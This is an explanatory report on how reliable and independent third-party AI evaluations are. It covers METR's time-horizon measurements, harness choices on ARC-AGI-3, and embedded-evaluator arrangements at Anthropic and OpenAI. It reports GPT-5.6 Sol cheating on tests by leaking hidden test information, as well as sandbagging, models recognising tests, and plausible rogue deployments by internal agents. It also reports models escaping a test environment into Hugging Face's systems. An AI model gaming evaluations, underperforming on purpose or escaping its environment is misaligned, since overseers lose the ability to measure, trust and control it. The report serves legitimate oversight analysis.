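# Reliability of Third-Party AI Model Evaluation: Jointly Instructed and Contested Evaluators

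## What a third-party evaluation claims and what makes it reliable

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people outside the company that developed it. The evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks, examines the developer's own evidence about it, or does both, and reports a finding. A regulator, court, company board or customer then acts on that finding. Government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms all do this work. Third-party evaluation gained standing in September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document voluntarily promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, both AI companies and evaluators concede that the science cannot yet ensure that AI systems behave as people intend.

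A regulator can get a finding in at least two ways. It can agree with the developer on a jointly instructed evaluator, a single person or body that takes instructions from both and reports to both. Or it can use a contested evaluation, in which evaluators with opposing interests challenge one another's findings before the regulator decides. How much either method can be trusted depends on where evaluations go wrong, which can happen at any stage between the developer's claim and the regulator's decision.

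### From claim to decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model, M, and wants to sell it. The developer claims that M is below a stated cyber-capability threshold, meaning that M cannot break into a defended company network and take control of it without help from a human expert. If a regulator accepts the claim, M goes on sale with ordinary safeguards; otherwise, the developer must strengthen the safeguards first. Real developers use thresholds of this kind. OpenAI judged that its models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to company documentation reported by the newsletter writer Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

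The evaluator first turns the claim into something testable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, describes its method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The method begins with a risk model, which describes the path from a capability to a harm, and derives from it a threshold that should trigger some action. For M, the risk model might describe how an unskilled criminal with a subscription could paralyse a hospital. The evaluator must also specify the kind of claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: what a model can do when someone pushes it hard, how well safeguards hold, and whether one model outperforms another. The claim about M concerns what it can do, so a test showing that M refuses every request to hack would support a different claim.

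The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. A product name can cover several checkpoints (saved states of the model from its training), with or without safety training or tools. UK AISI asks for a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, the ability to switch off safeguards, and the means to train the model further, because when a model refuses a task, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done it. When METR (2026), the Berkeley non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. Because of time pressure, UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it has not settled how close the resemblance must be.

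Then the evaluator chooses test tasks. These are stand-ins, since nobody will test M on a real hospital. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It has found that a model's results vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Interpreting a score also requires a baseline, either from people who attempted the same tasks or from other models.

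Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes the wording of prompts, extra training, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry after a mistake. It also includes setting how many tokens (fragments of text) the model may read and write. OpenAI's playbook cites a test in which UK AISI raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the tasks used for scoring will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

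The scoring rule turns what the model did into numbers. A captured flag is easy to score. For open-ended answers, UK AISI uses a second AI model to mark them against an expert-written rubric, and calibrates that model against human markers. The rule must also specify how to treat runs in which the model refused, the test environment broke or the model found a way round the task.

An evaluation produces a finding, usually an estimate with a margin of error. METR's best estimate was that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of software tasks 2 hours 42 minutes long, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors. OpenAI calls the measurement an evaluation and the broader judgement an assessment, which may also draw on documents and interviews. The decision is a further step and belongs to the regulator.

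UK AISI settles much of this before it receives a model. It writes down the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and even the form of the headline claims, and leaves only the final prompts and settings open. It does this mainly because developers give it little time, but fixing the scoring rule in advance also prevents an evaluator from picking the rule that gives the more convenient answer.

### Reliability, validity and independence

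Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent evaluations of the same model give the same finding. Validity is the degree to which a finding measures what the evaluator says it measures. Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose the tests, reach a finding and publish it without interference from anyone with a stake in the finding. An evaluation can have any one of these without the others, though people tend to confuse them and assume that an "independent evaluation" is a sound one.

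Suppose that M's developer pays and directs an evaluator who gives M the same 200 multiple-choice questions about hacking every month. A computer marks the answers, and the score barely changes from run to run. But the questions are public and were in M's training data, a problem evaluators call contamination, so the score measures M's memory. The evaluator is reliable, but it isn't independent and its test isn't a valid measure of hacking ability.

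A skilled hacker working for the developer might instead spend a week trying to break into a realistic practice network with M's help. She tests exactly what the threshold describes, so her work has a good claim to validity. But another hacker in another week might get much further, or nowhere. UK AISI acknowledges that its own expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, gives deep insight but usually covers each scenario only once. The first hacker's result could be badly off, and nobody can tell by how much without repeating the test.

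Independence alone does not make an evaluation reliable. An outsider with no ties to the developer and under no pressure will still produce a nearly worthless result if he has only a few days, an unfamiliar model and a handful of hastily written tasks. A milder version of this happens in practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra but got four, NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, puts the time often needed at twenty or more. SecureBio cut the scope of its tests and, to its credit, disclosed the shortfall, but disclosure does not make up for the lost testing time.

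Outsiders may be unable to judge the work of even a free and well-equipped evaluator. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. That estimate may be excellent, but METR admits that readers have to take its word for it.

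Evaluators also vary in how independent they are. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR wrote that it changed no conclusion because of their review. It also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Independence also depends on who appoints and pays the evaluator.

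When a regulator needs a yes-or-no answer, an unreliable or invalid evaluation can lead to two kinds of error. The evaluator can miss a dangerous capability that the model has, or raise a false alarm about one that it lacks. If the evaluator of M commits a miss, the regulator lets a capable hacking tool onto the market with ordinary safeguards. If the evaluator raises a false alarm, the developer loses time and money on protections that M did not need. Misses become more likely with weak elicitation, refusals, tasks that nobody could solve, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model that expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences. Contamination makes false alarms more likely. An evaluator can reduce one kind of error by moving the pass mark, but this increases the other, and only better testing reduces both.

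### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR gives a model a large set of software tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to a day, and fits a curve that links the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log t

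The numbers a and b come from the data. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is the t for which log t = a / b. The method needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. When a model solves nearly everything, the curve crosses one half beyond the longest tasks, at a point determined by a few results on those tasks.

That was already a difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, and cheating made it worse. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids to get a better result. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways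 from the runs it had.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The rows differ only in the evaluator's rule, not in the model or its recorded behaviour, and the highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure puts it far ahead of both.

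A run with cheating does not show that the model can do the task, so METR's standard rule is to count it as a failure. But a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, in which case this rule understates its ability. Excluding these runs avoids scoring them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row extends to 11,400 hours. For a cyber threshold like M's, a model that breaks into the scoring system has also shown some of the skill being tested.

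METR wrote that it considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion that mattered for the decision therefore rested partly on the developer's evidence when the evaluator's own instrument had failed. METR was open about this, but a decision-maker who read only the 11.3 figure would not have known it.

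Cheating had changed METR's estimates before. According to OpenAI, human review of the GPT-5.4 runs cut a first estimate of about 13 hours to about 6. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Sampling noise adds further uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 has a best estimate of 12 hours but an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

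Other critics doubt what the figure means. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived, because a computer must be able to score them all and few involve other people or scarce resources. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. The statistician William Fithian recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

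The measure is still useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, its original purpose, and a developer's playbook cites it as a good example of that. The objections apply when someone reads the hours as a forecast of what a model will do in an office. METR has since widened its tests. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the warning that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

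### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol was about scoring, while the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was about elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical person needs. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, ran Astra under two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the history when a long game fills the model's memory.

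| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. A decision-maker who saw only the Standard results would have concluded that the model needed extensive reasoning to do well.

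OpenAI had argued for a different harness two months earlier, after investigating why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored just 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work the game out afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in high scores, but it had found a real fault in how an outside test elicited its model, and anyone with access to the model and the public games could check the result.

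Both figures are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The news site TNW, which had also printed the comparison, later explained the mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large gain. ARC Prize's leaderboard now defines both harnesses.

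The regulator wants to know what an attacker could get out of M, and an attacker will not be limited to the minimal harness used to compare M with its competitors. OpenAI's playbook likewise recommends testing capability claims with the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use, and using a simpler, shared set-up for comparisons.

### Why "we found no dangerous capability" is hard to trust

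If M takes over the practice network once, and the evaluator confirms that it did so without cheating, the developer's claim is false. If M fails, the evaluator has learned only that this harness, with these prompts and this budget, did not produce a success. Concluding that M cannot do it requires several assumptions, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out: the evaluator has thought of all the relevant ways the model could do harm, a model that fails the stand-in tasks will also fail at the real thing, and the elicitation has drawn out what the model can do. Any of these assumptions can fail without the results showing it, and each failure produces a miss.

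A short run of failures proves little. Suppose the evaluator lets M attack the practice network ten times and M fails every time. If M's true chance of success were 5% per attempt, ten failures would still happen about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of ten), and an attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly get in. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. The evaluator would need about sixty straight failures to lower that limit to 5%. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. They also assume that the harness is right, which more attempts cannot establish. If an evaluator had seen only Astra's Standard results at low effort, more runs would have made the 17.5% figure more precise but still misleading.

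Developers' incentives make matters worse. When a low score embarrassed OpenAI, its researchers tracked down the two settings responsible. But on a test of dangerous capability, a low score lets the developer sell the model, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for a setting that would raise the score, even though it knows the model better than anyone. OpenAI says that it gives evaluators specific guidance on how to get the most out of its models, and UK AISI considers technical discussions with the developer's own testers essential. Even so, outside evaluators depend on help from a company that would gain if they missed a dangerous capability.

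A model may also hold back on its own. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models moderate their performance on evaluations, and METR has been improving automated monitors to detect this. The evidence so far is mixed. Apollo, another outside evaluator, placed GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its recorded reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. According to Zvi, OpenAI observed more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises tests does not necessarily underperform on them, but its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

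How much this weakens a clean result depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that an evaluator might be able to justify the claim that its elicitation was good enough when the danger is a human misusing the model. The evaluator can use resources the attacker won't have, such as a version of the model without safety training, and if it still can't elicit the dangerous capability, the attacker probably can't either. They see no current way to justify the claim when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the evaluator must then come close to the true limit of what the model can do. UK AISI wrote after about a year of testing that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a motivated attacker might, and that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

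Barnett and Thiergart still want evaluations to go ahead. They propose that developers publish the assumptions behind a negative finding and that outside experts review the justification for each. In M's case, the regulator would ask how many attacks failed, but also which version of M the evaluator attacked with, how much the evaluator spent, whether M was still improving when the money ran out, and whether anyone with a reason to find a stronger attack had tried to.

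## Who appoints, pays and controls evaluators today

A regulator weighing a finding about M should ask who chose the evaluator. In most evaluations in 2026, the developer did. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators got access to the leading companies' models either because the developer agreed to let them in or because it hired them. In both cases, the developer set the terms. Governments are slowly starting to take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois, for instance, will require outside audits starting in 2028.

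### Five powers over an evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on who appoints it, instructs it, pays it, grants it access and controls what it publishes. One party can hold all five powers, or several can share them.

A party that appoints the evaluator can choose one whose methods it likes. A developer, for example, can read what several firms have published about earlier models and hire the one with the mildest findings. This doesn't require corrupting anyone, and every test that follows may still be honest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers.

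Whoever instructs an evaluator decides the question, the scope and the timetable. M's developer could use this power to limit the evaluator to testing M's refusals and not its capabilities.

Evaluators can receive more than fees from developers. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator may also have other business with the developer that is worth more than the evaluation.

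The developer controls the evaluator's access by default because it holds the model. Access covers which version of the model the evaluator can test, which internal documents it can see, which staff it can question and how many days it gets. Unless the developer agrees to share this control, only a law can take it away.

Control over publication ranges from a veto to a right to redact particular passages. OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol was close to a veto. Redaction is milder because the evaluator's conclusion is still published, but readers may lose the evidence for it.

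Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, similarly distinguish authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects they coded, from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers judged independence by whether evaluators could continue without risk to their access. Most of the projects tested models on African languages and local uses rather than checking a developer's safety claims. But safety evaluators who depend on a company's infrastructure also have a reason to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even when nobody has threatened them.

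### METR at Anthropic

In March 2026, before Anthropic set up its present system, a METR employee spent three weeks inside the company attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems and report that it uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within the company with access close to an employee's.

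METR also ran a wider exercise that spring, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission. METR thanked the companies for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier work. However, each company received a private report and could still approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, according to the posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

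In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators permanently. The company announced its terms on 15 October in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). There are three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
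- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier. METR was the only evaluator in it in October.

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. METR's researchers on other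 Anthropic projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms are better for METR than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

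Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because outsiders can't see the risks well enough. It admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decides each evaluator's tier. METR can publish an unwelcome finding, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR there, and it can decline to renew the arrangement.

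Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR is not independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. METR replies that it receives no funding from the large laboratories, which addresses concerns about money but not about shared outlook. An evaluator with the same assumptions as the developer might overlook the same risks even without pressure from the developer.

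### What redaction costs the reader

METR's published record suggests that an unpaid evaluator can criticise its host. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed little risk through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected in particular to the sample size, broad questions and framing of a staff survey about how employees used the models.

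In November, METR published two more documents on Anthropic, the assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research and a review of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

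These documents came from an earlier agreement, separate from the embedded team. It let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader right than it now has over the embedded team's reports. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to withhold.

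Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about.

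This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator bound by confidentiality. If a regulator had been party to the agreement, it could have checked METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's secrets to competitors. Instead, only people who worked for Anthropic or METR could compare the evidence with the conclusions.

The wording of a redaction clause also matters. In a separate project, Anthropic let three research groups, including METR, study patterns in about 250,000 conversations with Claude, its AI model. The company limited its contractual right of review to four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information and the accuracy of the research (Anthropic, 2026). Accuracy is the hardest ground to contain, because a company that dislikes a finding will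 often sincerely believe it is inaccurate.

### Accenture and the payment problem

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture on 18 September, before settling terms with METR. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture bought in March 2026, leads the work, which covers attacks on Anthropic's models, tests of their safeguards and assessments of whether the models behave as intended.

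Anthropic and Accenture have each promised at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's press release describes the purpose more broadly, as AI safety. Neither source describes the $1 billion as a fee that Anthropic pays Accenture. However, Anthropic does fund Accenture's evaluation work directly for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

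Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Payment by the developer fits badly with that standard, and Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it says government money or a pooled fund should eventually pay for such work. METR was due to pilot embedded evaluation with its own resources.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. In 2025 the two launched a commercial partnership to bring Claude into the operations of Accenture's clients, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product that colleagues recommend to customers. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% in the 24 hours around the evaluation announcement, so investors evidently valued the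 relationship. The agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture can evaluate other developers' models, which makes it less dependent on Anthropic. This does not show that Accenture's findings will be lenient, and the company has its own reputation to protect, but a regulator would have good reason to want a second opinion.

Accenture's access was also less certain than the first announcement implied. In September, Anthropic said embedded evaluators had access comparable to an employee's. By mid-October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

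### OpenAI: the Hugging Face investigation and the November agreements

OpenAI first brought in embedded evaluators because of an accident in July 2026, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate how the models had behaved. METR charged no fee.

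METR reported limits on its investigation that would matter to any court or regulator using its findings. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The small team also had far too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents under investigation did, but they could not rerun the events or test a theory about why they happened.

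In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. According to Zvi, the company said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether that was justified. The researchers have publicly criticized the rules for outside evaluators, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they had to negotiate when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

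Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right that OpenAI's rules are too restrictive. Either way, the dismissals may affect later evaluations, because embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff, and OpenAI's staff now know that colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. They differ considerably in scope.

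Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

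The agreement also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the change in the system's logs. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact.

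The term has a defensible purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken and an evaluator can misunderstand a casual remark. But it gives the developer a say over evidence that documents and logs do not capture. A request for attestation might also reveal which engineer had spoken. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce that risk.

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the alignment of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine saved versions of the model. But OpenAI chose the run, and acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the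 two organisations agreeing its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer follow-up in early 2027. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of its findings. Zvi considers this close to contract work, which seems fair. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

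These agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. They are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main reasons for putting outsiders inside a company. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thinks the projects are a worthwhile first step. OpenAI responds that norms for embedded assessment do not exist yet and that it developed its procedures with the evaluators' input.

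The table shows who held each power in the two companies' arrangements and in testing by government institutes. "Unclear" marks terms that the companies and evaluators have not clearly set out.

| Evaluator and developer | Appoints | Instructs | Pays | Grants access | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, within the areas open to it | METR's donors | Anthropic, near employee level | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
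| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic sets a narrow scope | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreed between them | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's rights |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed between them | Unclear | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redaction and attestation |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI picks the training run, METR the priorities | METR's donors | OpenAI | Unclear |
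| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed between them | Unclear | OpenAI | No public results on internal models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed, mainly to serve OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | Their governments | The institutes | Their governments | Developer, by agreement | Depends on the agreement |

### Government institutes

Anthropic lists the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models. The first two are government bodies, which solves the problems of appointment and pay. M's developer could not replace UK AISI with a more lenient institute or cut its budget after a bad result.

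Access is still a weakness. The institutes have relied on developers' agreement to obtain models before release, and UK AISI gets little time with them. Neither institute has the regulatory power to keep a model off the market. Developers cooperate for the technical help, for credibility or to stay on good terms with the government, and they could stop if they decided those benefits were no longer worth the trouble.

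Governments that test models jointly also differ in how much of the work they control. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a 2025 test of AI agents, but no document shows that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. A public evaluator can thus be independent of the developer and still depend on another government for its methods or computers.

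### Laws and bills

American lawmakers have settled on the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. Their measures differ in which powers they take from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues survey the main measures, and the table adds the two European provisions.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Effect |
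|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | The developer | Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | The state designates qualified IVOs | Would-be IVOs need designation by 2028; developers need not use one |
| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Not applicable | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | The state, which can select up to five IVOs | Pilot assessments against state standards |
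| FRONTIER AI Act (US Congress) | Introduced July 2026; not enacted | The Department of Commerce licenses IVOs | Assessment of large frontier developers every six months |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | In use; developers sign voluntarily | The developer | Outside evaluation of the most capable models |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In law | The Commission | Experts may evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf |

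Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside scrutiny of developers. Under its law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. An auditor would not have to test whether M can break into a network to find that M's developer had fully followed its framework.

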